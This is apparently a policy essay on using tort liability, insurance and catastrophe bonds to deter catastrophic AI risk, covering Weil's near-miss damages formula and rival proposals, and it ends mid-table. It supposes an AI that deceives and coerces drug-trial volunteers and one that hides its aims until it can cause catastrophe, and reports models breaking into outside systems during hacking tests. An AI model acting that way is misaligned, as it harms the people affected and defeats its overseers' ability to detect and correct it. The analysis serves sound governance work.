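People who win an injury lawsuit normally receive *compensatory damages*, which cover their own loss. Courts sometimes add *punitive damages*, usually because the defendant behaved especially badly. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, and proposes a new kind of punitive damages to deal with them.

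In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The developer was lucky that the deception came to light in a drug trial, because a system with larger goals might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do far more damage. A near miss in this sense has real victims, and without them nobody could sue.

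To work out the right award, let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *m* the probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The developer should expect to pay as much as the harm it expects to cause, so the award *D* has to satisfy *m* × *D* = *p* × *H*. That gives

*D* = *p* × *H* / *m*

Suppose a system has a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If it has a 1% chance of a near miss, the award for a near miss has to be $100 billion for the expected award to equal the expected harm.

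Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the award among victims. Each one receives

*N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

Here *N* is the expected uncompensable harm, *CP* is the victim's own loss and *CT* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved this kind of injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average for all the injuries the system might cause.

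In the drug trial, a 1% chance of $10 million in injuries makes *CT* $100,000. If *N* is $1 billion and the injury is of an average kind, each of the 100 victims receives $1 billion, for the same total of $100 billion.

Weil's figures for the trial leave out the division by *m*. The system has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $2 billion, and the victims share that amount in damages, at $20 million each. This is the right amount only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of a near miss was 1%, the developer could expect to pay only $20 million in total for imposing $2 billion of expected harm.

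### Why frequent losses separate developers better

Under the formula, the award for each near miss equals the cost of the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe, which is 100 in the example. If that ratio is about the same for all developers, a court can set the right award without knowing how risky any of them is. Risky developers will then pay more in total than safe ones because they will have more near misses.

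This example uses the rare risks from earlier, with a yearly chance of catastrophe of 0.001% for the safe developer and 0.1% for the risky one. With 100 near misses per catastrophe, their yearly chances of a near miss are 0.1% and 10%. Each developer has $100 billion to lose and is considering a release that would earn it $7 billion a year. The table leaves out ordinary compensation.

| Rule | Safe developer's average yearly cost | Risky developer's average yearly cost | Who releases |
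|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only after a catastrophe | $1 million | $100 million | Both |
| Pay $100 billion per near miss | $100 million | $10 billion | Safe only |
| The same, insured at one average premium | $5.05 billion | $5.05 billion | Both |
| The same, insured at accurate premiums | $100 million | $10 billion | Safe only |

Near-miss damages raise the difference between the two developers' annual costs from $99 million to $9.9 billion. Only a developer that believed it was fairly safe would then go ahead with a release, so the release is evidence of that belief.

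Counting near misses would also make it easier to set a bond that separates these two developers. If a developer forfeits its bond only after a catastrophe, the largest bond that separates them is just 2% bigger than the smallest. If it also forfeits the bond after a near miss, any bond between $3.3 billion and $9.8 billion would work. An observer would need about 29 years without an incident, rather than about 3,000, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a developer was safe.

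The third row of the table shows a problem with the other half of Weil's plan, compulsory insurance. If an insurer can't tell the developers apart and charges both the same premium, the risky developer releases its system after all.

But leaving developers uninsured works only if they are rich enough to pay the damages. A risky developer worth $2 billion would lose at most $2 billion in a near miss, or $200 million a year on average, so it would still release a product that earned $7 billion. Weil would let developers self-insure, which would keep their own money at stake, if investors gave them enough spare capital.

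It's also doubtful that anyone would sell the insurance. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said his understanding was that policies tend to top out around $10 billion. With 100 near misses per catastrophe, awards of that size can account for catastrophes of up to $1 trillion, a tenth of the one in the example. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would lower the limit to $30 billion.

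State law may not allow such policies. Courts in California and New York generally forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because the wrongdoer would then escape the punishment. Legislators there would have to change that rule before they could make the insurance compulsory. If developers were rich enough to pay the damages themselves, however, the rule would help separate safe developers from risky ones.

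### What courts would have to change

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs in most AI cases won't be able to prove either. Judges are also wary of awards that are many times the victim's loss. In the drug trial, Weil's $20 million is 200 times each victim's loss, and the $1 billion produced by the full formula is 10,000 times. Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to make such a large change themselves, since Polinsky and Shavell, scholars far more prestigious than he is, had failed to persuade them to adopt a similar theory. State legislatures could change the rules instead, which would also warn developers in advance.

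A jury would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause one, then estimate how likely the system is to be capable of each and how likely it would be to act on that capability. The sum is a lower bound on the expected harm, since evaluators may have missed some dangers. The jury should base its estimate on what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time of release, without treating the near miss itself as proof that the risk was high.

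Weil points out that juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as they aren't biased overall, because developers respond to the average award they expect. In the table, a jury that was equally likely to award $50 billion or $150 billion would have the same effect as one that always awarded $100 billion, if the developer could pay $150 billion.

The jury's harder task is to estimate the number of near misses per catastrophe. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so the two sides' experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, and neither could prove the other wrong.

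### A system that waits

A system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm might never cause a near miss. Suppose one developer's system is error-prone, with a 1% chance of a near miss and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe. A second developer's system waits until it can do enormous harm, and has a 0.1% chance of a near miss and a 1% chance of a catastrophe. If the award for a near miss is $100 billion, the first developer expects to pay $1 billion and the second only $100 million, although the second system is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. An observer who judged the developers by their liability costs would wrongly conclude that the second was safer. The correct award for the second system would be $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output.

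Developers could also make their systems look more like the patient one. Weil worries that a company might eliminate the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In principle the formula corrects for this. If a filter cut the clumsy system's near misses from 1% to 0.1% and did nothing else, the award would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the average cost would still be $1 billion. But if the company had only $100 billion to lose, its average cost would fall to $100 million. The formula fails once the award exceeds what the company can pay, which is most likely for systems with the fewest near misses.

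Weil's main reply is that developers need only expect near misses, and that few have to occur. A system with hidden aims may act early and fail, because its developer might retrain it and change those aims if it waited. Other systems will have narrow or short-term goals that getting caught afterwards wouldn't affect, like the one whose only goal was to complete its drug trial. Even if one system would never cause a near miss, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure in advance which it has built.

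These replies are plausible for the systems of 2026, which do get caught. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during hacking tests had victims outside the companies and revealed abilities that could do much more damage. But those models had instructions to hack something, so the incidents are little evidence of whether a system with aims of its own would hide those aims. Anthropic also took seven months to find one of the break-ins, and a victim can't sue over a harm that nobody has traced to an AI.

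Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, concedes that the plan depends on how many warning shots occur for each catastrophe. With 1,000, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable amount, but with only ten they probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks. If warning shots turn out to be rare, Weil would consider having a regulator approve systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, and the regulator's tests would then have to identify the risky developers. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil would present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages, so Weil evidently doesn't think warning shots have proved too rare for the plan.

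### Hanson, McCluskey and Soares

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", named after a slang word for an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to stop. Hanson also wanted extra damages when an AI caused a harm that resembled a disaster, but would calculate them with a fixed formula. The court would check for eight warning signs, such as deception by the AI or negligent monitoring by its owner, and multiply the damages again for each one present. If each sign multiplied them by five, damages for a $10 million harm would be $1.25 billion with three signs and $3.9 trillion with all eight.

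This gives juries less to argue about and lets a developer work out in advance what each kind of failure would cost. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and weights every sign equally, and that many signs are matters of degree. For screening, predictability may be worth some inaccuracy, because a developer's response to a penalty can reveal what it knows only if the developer can foresee the penalty. Hanson's formula would also fail to cover the patient system.

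Peter McCluskey, who has written in support of Hanson's idea, would require the most ambitious AI laboratories to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The government would choose the amount of cover and insurers would set the price. In the outcome McCluskey hoped for, insurers would at first demand more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable laboratories, then sell one policy a year later for $5 billion and several more after another six months for $3 billion. McCluskey put the chance of this at 10%, and thought it much more likely that companies would avoid the requirement by claiming that their research wasn't the risky kind.

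McCluskey worried more about overconfident companies than about those that knowingly risked everyone's lives. An insurer could refuse to cover an overconfident company or charge it a high premium, which a bond can't do. But the insurer would first have to recognise the danger, and in one of McCluskey's scenarios insurers never learn enough to give useful safety advice.

Nate Soares, a researcher who wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, said a saner world would instead demand "apocalypse insurance". Since nobody could collect after human extinction, the developer would pay everyone in advance for the risk it imposed. At $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use, a developer with even a 0.001% yearly chance of killing eight billion people would owe $800 billion a year, or $100 per person.

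This is closer to a tax than to insurance, and it can't reveal whether a developer is safe or risky. The developer pays the same amount whether or not the harm happens, so its private beliefs about its risk don't affect the cost. Somebody else has to estimate the risk first. Soares suggested that large prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help society notice the danger, but he didn't work out a full scheme and doubted that the world could run one.

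| Proposal | When the developer pays | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Weil | After a near miss, or through premiums | A jury sets the award and an insurer sets the premium |
| Hanson | After a harm with warning signs | Legislators, through a fixed formula |
| McCluskey | Through premiums | Insurers |
| Soares | Before any harm | Whoever society trusts to estimate the risk |

Hanson's scheme is the least demanding for outsiders because they only have to recognise what went wrong, while the other three schemes need somebody to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

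### What developers stand to lose in 2026

None of these four proposals is law. Under existing American law, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Courts don't normally ask whether it was reasonable to release the system at all. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was necessary. A developer that runs all the usual tests is therefore fairly safe from lawsuits even if it privately believes the tests are inadequate, so negligence law gives it little reason to act on that belief.

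Weil would replace this with strict liability, under which taking care is no defence. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. They could extend it to advanced AI, though Weil thinks they are unlikely to do so without prompting.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) is a model bill that would make the extension by statute. Developers of the most powerful models would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would also void contracts that force customers to cover the developer's costs, and make developers that release a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) liable for five years for foreseeable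 catastrophes.

The threshold is low compared with Weil's catastrophes, and the bill would add up harms over any 12-month period, so a series of smaller accidents could reach it. This makes a payment more likely, and therefore more useful for separating safe developers from risky ones. But a system that came close to killing a million people and hurt only ten would fall below the threshold. The institute's summary lists no requirement that developers carry insurance or prove they have assets, so the bill would do little to deter judgment-proof developers.

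The Trump administration also says it favors liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9 the president's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may be too weak for this, and that courts haven't settled whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an AI agent does. A developer can't estimate what such a vague threat would cost it, so its response reveals little about whether it is safe or risky.

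*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A House Democrat later circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If the Senate draft's duty of care works like ordinary negligence, a developer could meet it by following standard practice, however risky it privately thought its system was.

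In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, which Weil quotes, Anthropic preferred "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" to enforcement before any harm. A developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil answered that best practices may not be good enough, and that nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes. Under Anthropic's approach, a developer would lose money only if a catastrophe happened, the courts still worked and its safety plan was substandard, so liability would be a very weak test of what the developer believes about its own risk.

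More recently Anthropic has focused on stopping dangerous models before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that measures like transparency laws are "not enough". The company circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block models that threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of it. The draft may not show everything Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team saying that the draft left some ideas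 out.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Developers can be fined for breaking the law's disclosure and reporting rules, but the law doesn't make them pay for the catastrophe itself.

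Those fines are tiny for such rich companies. In New York, a first violation will cost up to $1 million once the law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is less than one part in 100,000 of the money Anthropic has on hand. California's and New York's laws don't require developers to carry insurance or prove they could pay for a catastrophe, and insurance isn't among the main features AEI lists for the three states. Safe and risky developers can both publish a framework and file their reports while risking almost nothing.

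### Insurers or hired auditors

Legislators have shown more interest in outside auditors than in compulsory insurance. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organizations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

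AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that these schemes are all flawed because the developer would typically choose and pay the auditor. An auditor known for strictness could lose clients to a more lenient one. The essay proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. An auditor that approves it for a $10 million fee keeps the fee even if the loss occurs, and risks only its reputation and perhaps its licence. An insurer that covered the loss for an annual premium of $10 million would lose $30 million a year on average, so it has good reason to find out the true risk and charge for it.

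An insurer may also care about dangers that an individual customer would ignore. A blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, illustrates this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has no financial reason to care about that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers might pay for safety research that would help all of them.

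Like a mutual, an insurer has little reason to inspect when harms are rare. If the $2 billion loss has a 0.001% chance of happening each year, the insurer expects to pay only $20,000 a year. It also has no financial reason to care about damage above the policy's limit, so it would treat a $3 billion accident and a $3 trillion one alike. Near-miss damages would give insurers more reason to inspect by making large claims more frequent, if they were willing to cover those damages.

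Developers would still choose their insurer. An insurer with little capital could charge less than careful rivals, collect premiums for years and go bankrupt at the first big claim, much like Oz, the fund manager who sold options. McCluskey feared that some countries would tolerate such insurers. A compulsory scheme would therefore need a regulator to check that insurers could pay claims.

Insurers may also prefer not to look closely at their clients' systems. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article whose author has worked in cyber insurance, notes that an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it can itself face a negligence claim. Clients resist sharing internal data in case the insurer uses it against them in a dispute. Testing a company's chatbot from outside doesn't reveal what its AI agents have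 permission to do, or what happens when they make a wrong decision.

For these reasons, insurers will probably need their own auditors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly because independent verification would let an insurance market develop. But if insurers rely on certificates from auditors that developers chose, the conflict of interest that insurance was supposed to remove will remain. It would be better for the insurer to choose and pay the auditor, since the insurer loses money if the auditor is too lenient.

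## Catastrophe bonds and the two plans to issue them for AI

Insurers will sell a frontier developer at most a few hundred million dollars of cover, but investors have far more money. At the end of June 2026, they held $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds, mostly covering storms and earthquakes, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). *AI Governance through Markets* suggested that a large AI disaster might lead to a similar market for AI. Two 2026 proposals would start one before any such disaster, and both would make riskier developers pay investors more.

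### From sale to payout

Suppose an insurer in Florida wants $100 million of cover against hurricanes. The insurer, called the *sponsor*, sets up a *special purpose vehicle*, a company that exists only for this deal. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from the vehicle, which holds the money as *collateral* in safe assets such as government debt. Each year the insurer pays the vehicle a premium, which the vehicle passes on to investors as a *coupon*. Investors also receive the interest on the collateral, but the figures below exclude it.

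The bond usually runs for three years (Burnecki, Teuerle and Zdeb, 2025, *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions*). If no hurricane sets off the trigger in that time, investors get their $100 million back; otherwise, the insurer receives some or all of it.

Investors can't default, because the vehicle already holds their money, but this makes the cover expensive. An ordinary insurer can promise far more than it holds, since its customers are unlikely to claim all at once. A catastrophe bond needs a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says this is why such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

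Before the sale, a modelling firm estimates the *expected loss*, the share of investors' money that the bond would lose in an average year. A bond with a 4% yearly chance of losing half its collateral has an expected loss of 2%. The bond's *multiple* is its coupon divided by its expected loss, and it measures how much investors charge for taking the risk.

In the second quarter of 2026, the average coupon was 6.63% and the average multiple was 2.29, according to Artemis. On a $100 million bond, the sponsor would pay investors $6.63 million a year. Investors would lose about $2.89 million on average and keep the other $3.74 million.

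Multiples depend on more than the danger. In the second quarter of 2023, when cover was scarce, the average multiple was 4.82, so a bond with a 2% expected loss would have paid about 9.6%. At the average multiple three years later, the same bond would have paid only 4.6%. Investors also tend to charge higher multiples for rarer disasters. In 2023 and 2024, many bonds with expected losses below 1% paid more than ten times the expected loss. An outsider who sees only the coupon therefore can't tell how much of it reflects the risk.

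Very safe developers might also struggle to interest investors. Evans (2026), in *Cat bond market breadth expands, issuance concentrates in 1% to 3% EL*, reports that sales have concentrated on bonds with expected losses of 1% to 3%. The lowest expected loss of any bond sold in the second quarter was 0.13%, which is still higher than the 0.1% yearly risk used for a developer in earlier examples.

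### Three kinds of trigger

Most catastrophe bonds pay according to the sponsor's actual losses. Others pay when a measured event occurs, such as an earthquake of a given strength, or when losses across the whole industry exceed a set total.

| Trigger | Share of sales, second quarter of 2026 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's actual losses | 81% | Payout matches the loss | Slow and open to dispute |
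| Industry's total losses | 15% | Harder for one sponsor to manipulate | May not match the sponsor's loss |
| Measured event | 3% | Quick to check | May not match the sponsor's loss |

The insurer Beazley used the first kind in September 2024, when it raised $210 million to cover its own losses from very large cyber incidents. Investors in such a bond depend on how carefully the sponsor chose its customers. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), points out that investors may also have to wait, because adding up the losses takes time and the parties can disagree about what counts as a single event.

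The $320 million of pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in June 2017 paid out only if an outbreak reached a certain size, growth rate and geographic spread. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without meeting these conditions, because too few of them died in a second country. The coronavirus met the conditions, but only at the end of March 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic. Investors then lost $132.5 million.

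*Basis risk* is the chance that a bond's payout won't match the sponsor's loss. It could be high for a bond with an AI trigger. A government can count deaths from a virus, and weather stations record wind speeds independently of insurers. But often the only evidence that a model had broken out of a test would be in the developer's own logs.

### A trigger that ignores what the sponsor knows

A trigger based on actual losses exposes investors to adverse selection, because a sponsor that privately expects large losses will be more eager to sell them the bond. With a trigger based on wind speed, investors don't need to know how risky the sponsor is, because no insurer can affect the wind speed. *Catastrophe Bonds and Reinsurance* (Finken and Laux, 2009) showed that such a bond can lower the price of ordinary reinsurance for safe insurers.

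*ART versus reinsurance*, an earlier paper by Brandts and Laux (2005), sets out the model in detail. Each insurer's current reinsurer has learned whether that insurer is safe or risky, but rival reinsurers don't know. If a rival offers everyone the average price, the current reinsurer matches it for safe insurers and lets the risky ones leave. Rivals therefore have to charge more, which allows the current reinsurer to overcharge safe insurers.

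Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of striking each year. If it strikes, a safe insurer has a 20% chance of losing $100 million, and a risky one has a 60% chance. The fair premium for reinsurance is therefore $2 million for the safe insurer and $6 million for the risky one. Half of insurers are safe, and an insurer without reinsurance would suffer another $200 million of damage to its business after a loss. In the model's equilibrium, a safe insurer pays an average of about $4.6 million for reinsurance.

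Suppose insurers can now issue a bond that pays $100 million when the wind reaches a certain speed, at a price equal to its average payout. The bond would fail to pay for one in five of the safe insurer's losses. This basis risk would cost the safe insurer an average of $800,000 a year, so it will pay at most $2.8 million for reinsurance. Its reinsurer knows this and cuts the premium to $2.8 million. The safe insurer saves about $1.8 million a year even though nobody issues the bond.

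Investors would charge safe and risky insurers the same coupon for this bond, because both have the same chance of a payout. The trigger doesn't depend on the sponsor's private information, which protects investors from adverse selection but also means the coupon can't reveal that information.

However, an insurer's choice between the bond and reinsurance can reveal whether it is safe or risky. Brandts and Laux describe a case in which reinsurers find it too expensive to investigate their customers. In the second period, safe insurers issue the bond, and risky ones buy reinsurance at the full rate for risky insurers. In the storm example, a safe insurer would rather accept $800,000 of basis risk than pay $4 million too much for reinsurance. A risky insurer would pay a fair price for reinsurance, so it has no reason to accept the basis risk.

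For this to work with AI, the trigger would have to track the developer's losses without depending on how safe the developer is. Wind speed does this for a hurricane insurer, but it is hard to think of anything comparable for a catastrophe that the developer's own model causes. An industry total doesn't solve the problem, because Brandts and Laux assume that each sponsor is a negligible part of the total. Suppose there are five developers, and four of them together have a 2% yearly chance of setting off an industry trigger. The fifth would put the yearly chance of a trigger at about 2.1% if it were safe and about 4% if it were risky. A risky developer would therefore know that a bond priced for the average developer was a bargain.

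### The coupons five developers would pay

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that each frontier developer sponsor catastrophe bonds against AI disasters, either voluntarily or as a condition of a licence. Weil also devised the plan for near-miss damages. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk and could benefit from a market that needed such measurements.

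They assume an expected loss of 2% a year, while stressing that the true figure is highly uncertain. Investors would want extra pay for an unfamiliar danger, so the coupon would be the expected loss plus four to six times the expected loss:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

These are multiples of five to seven by the market's usual definition, which divides the whole coupon by the expected loss. They are more than twice the average in the second quarter of 2026. Multiples that high are plausible for a disaster nobody has modelled before.

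Reti and Weil think a large developer could afford about $10 million a year. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each paid that much, investors would receive $50 million a year. At coupons of 10% to 14%, this would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral, or $70 million to $100 million per developer. The total collateral would cover at most 0.5% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

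Under this plan, each developer would pay a coupon consisting of a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety rating. An independent body would rate every developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, drawing on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

The proposal doesn't give the size of the surcharge. Suppose the best developer pays a coupon of 10% and the worst pays 14%, the two ends of the estimated range. On $70 million to $100 million of collateral, the worst developer would pay only about $3 million to $4 million a year more than the best. For a company worth $1 trillion, $4 million is 0.0004% of its value. A release that earned $7 billion a year, as in an earlier example, would bring in about $19 million a day, so skipping a safety test to release it one day sooner would bring in more than four years of the extra coupon payments.

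A larger market would widen the gap. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory. If five developers split that equally, the gap would be $24 million to $40 million a year for each. For the gap to reach $500 million, the value of lighter regulation in earlier examples, each developer would need a $12.5 billion bond. Five such bonds would total $62.5 billion, nearly as much as the whole catastrophe bond market in June 2026.

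Even then, any separation of safe developers from risky ones would come from the index. If the index were accurate enough to separate them, a regulator could charge each developer a fee based on its rating without involving any investors. Linking an inaccurate index to a bond wouldn't make it more accurate. The index would have the same two error rates as the certifier discussed earlier.

Investors would have a reason to check the ratings, because they would lose money if a dangerous developer got a good one. If the index set a developer's coupon at 10% and investors thought 14% was fair, the bond would trade below its face value. A regulator could treat that discount as a warning. But investors would need evidence to judge the risk, so Reti and Weil would have developers publish risk measurements and submit to outside audits. The bond might help turn those disclosures into a price, but a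 developer could still withhold whatever the auditors failed to find.

According to the proposal, a failure to sell would also be informative because it would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might instead stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or thought a court would take ten years to apply it. Any of these reasons would discourage them from buying a safe developer's bond too.

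The proposal leaves the choice of trigger to experiment. Using a court's award of damages as the trigger would be accurate but slow. A measured event would be faster, and Reti and Weil's example is an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. They also suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and investors lose it only if a court later finds the developer liable. This would reduce false alarms, but investors would still have to wait for the court.

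Using an industry total would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible. But Reti and Weil acknowledge that it could weaken each developer's reason to be careful, because all of them would share the cost of one company's failure. They hope that coupons linked to the index would make up for this. The index would then provide nearly all the incentive to be careful, and it would also be the only means of separating safe developers from risky ones.

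If sponsoring a bond were voluntary and every developer paid the same coupon, the bonds would also suffer from adverse selection. On $100 million of cover, a developer with a 2% yearly risk would get back an average of $2 million a year for its $10 million coupon, while one with a 0.1% risk would get back $100,000.

### A yield that falls when the trigger gets harder

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose bonds for the failures of present-day systems, such as persistently making false statements or exploiting a loophole in the instructions. They think nobody can list all such failures in advance, so each developer would write its own trigger. Auditors would rate the developer and its trigger, and investors would decide what yield to demand. If the harm occurred, the victims would receive the investors' money directly from escrow.

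Their mathematical model has one typical investor with one unit of money, which can go into a safe asset or an AI risk bond. The AI system will have some impact on the world, good or bad. If the impact is worse than a threshold *τ*, the investor loses everything. Otherwise, the bond pays a return *R*. The investor believes that the average impact is *μ* and that the possible impacts spread out around it by an amount *s*. These beliefs imply a probability *F* that the bond will wipe out the investor:

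*F* = 1 / (1 + e^((*μ* − *τ*)/*s*))

The return has to rise until the investor is equally happy with either asset. If *r* is the return on the safe asset and *a* measures how much the investor dislikes risk, this happens when

*R* = (1/*a*) × ln[(1 − *F*) / (e^(−*ar*) − *F*)]

Papyshev and colleagues derive two propositions from this condition. The first is that a higher average impact lowers the yield, because investors see less chance of a disaster. The second is that less uncertainty also lowers the yield, as long as the expected impact is better than the trigger. They conclude that developers can save money by making their systems safer and explaining them better.

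The example in the table measures impact in billions of dollars and assumes that the safe asset pays 5% and that *a* is 1.

| Case | Average impact | Spread (*s*) | Harm needed to set off the trigger | Chance of payout | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 2.5 | $10 billion | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Safer system | +$2.5 billion | 2.5 | $10 billion | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| More predictable system | 0 | 2.0 | $10 billion | 0.7% | 6.3% |
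| Harder trigger | 0 | 2.5 | $12.5 billion | 0.7% | 6.3% |

The second and third rows illustrate the two propositions. The last row is a problem for the proposal. Papyshev and colleagues argue that developers won't write weak triggers, because investors would demand a higher yield if a trigger was too lenient or too narrow. But in their equation, a trigger that is harder to reach lowers the yield, since investors are less likely to lose their money. A developer could therefore get the same saving of 2.2 percentage points by changing one number in the contract as by making its system safer.

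Investors might well demand a higher yield if the trigger were too vague for them to tell what would cost them their money. A trigger can also be clear but too narrow to protect victims. For example, a bond that paid only if an AI system destroyed exactly three power stations would be very cheap to issue but would protect almost nobody. The developer and the investors would both gain from a narrower trigger, because the developer could pay a lower yield and the investors would be less likely to lose their money. Auditors or a regulator would have to stop them from narrowing it too far.

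The model also leaves out what developers privately know. It assumes that even the developer doesn't know the true probabilities, and that only the investor's beliefs affect the yield. It includes one kind of developer, which makes no choices. The two propositions show how a yield would respond if investors already believed that one system was safer than another, but not how investors would find out which system was safer.

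Private knowledge could reverse the argument about disclosure. Suppose a developer knows that its system causes $2.5 billion of harm on average, while investors believe the average impact is zero. If the developer reveals this and explains the system well enough that *s* falls from 2.5 to 2, investors will raise their estimate of the chance of a payout from 1.8% to 2.3%. The yield will rise from 8.5% to about 9.5%, so the developer would save money by saying nothing. Investors might treat silence as a bad sign, but a model would need at least two types of developer to show when they should.

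Papyshev and colleagues rely on auditors to give investors the information. A neutral third party would assign auditors from an approved pool, and the auditors couldn't sell other services to the same developer. These are sensible protections against conflicts of interest. The auditors would certify that the developer followed the best available practices, without trying to predict what its system would do. Two developers that followed the same practices would get the same certificate, even if one had seen alarming results.

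They also say that the loss of principal encourages developers to reduce risk, but the principal belongs to the investors. The developer would lose money only through the coupons it pays, or through higher coupons on its next bond. It also couldn't spend the principal, which would be held in escrow. The yield is therefore the price of cover, and a developer could avoid a high yield by not issuing a bond, unless the law required one.

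The escrow does make the bond a good way to compensate victims. Papyshev and colleagues accept that a fully funded bond lacks the main advantage of insurance, which is that the same capital can cover many independent risks. But the bond's money will be available even if a disaster bankrupts the developer and its insurers. A regulator might reasonably want that protection even if the bond did nothing to show which developers were safe.

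### Making the developer keep part of the risk

A sponsor's choice of cover could reveal whether it is safe or risky if the cheaper cover left it with more of the risk. Brandts and Laux consider a menu like the one Rothschild and Stiglitz proposed, with full cover at the risky rate and partial cover at the safe rate. In the storm example, the partial cover must pay nothing after a quarter of the insurer's losses to deter a risky insurer. The safe insurer accepts this gap, which costs it $1 million on average, slightly more than the $800,000 of basis risk on the wind-speed bond.

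This menu works because an uncovered loss does another $200 million of damage to the insurer's business. Like the original menu, it wouldn't separate safe from risky developers among AI developers that are rich or judgment-proof unless they had to deposit cash.

Suppose the law requires every developer to have $1 billion of protection. A developer can sponsor a bond for the full amount, or deposit part of it in cash and sponsor a bond for the rest. If the trigger occurs, the developer and the investors both lose the money they put up. Investors charge 4.6% if they think a developer has a 2% yearly risk, in line with the average multiple in 2026. They charge 1% if they think the risk is 0.1%, which is a higher multiple because the event is rarer. As before, tying up cash costs 5% a year. Investors assume that any developer that deposits cash is safe, so they charge it 1% on the rest.

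| Developer's own share | Safe developer's average yearly cost | Risky developer's average yearly cost | Who prefers it to full cover |
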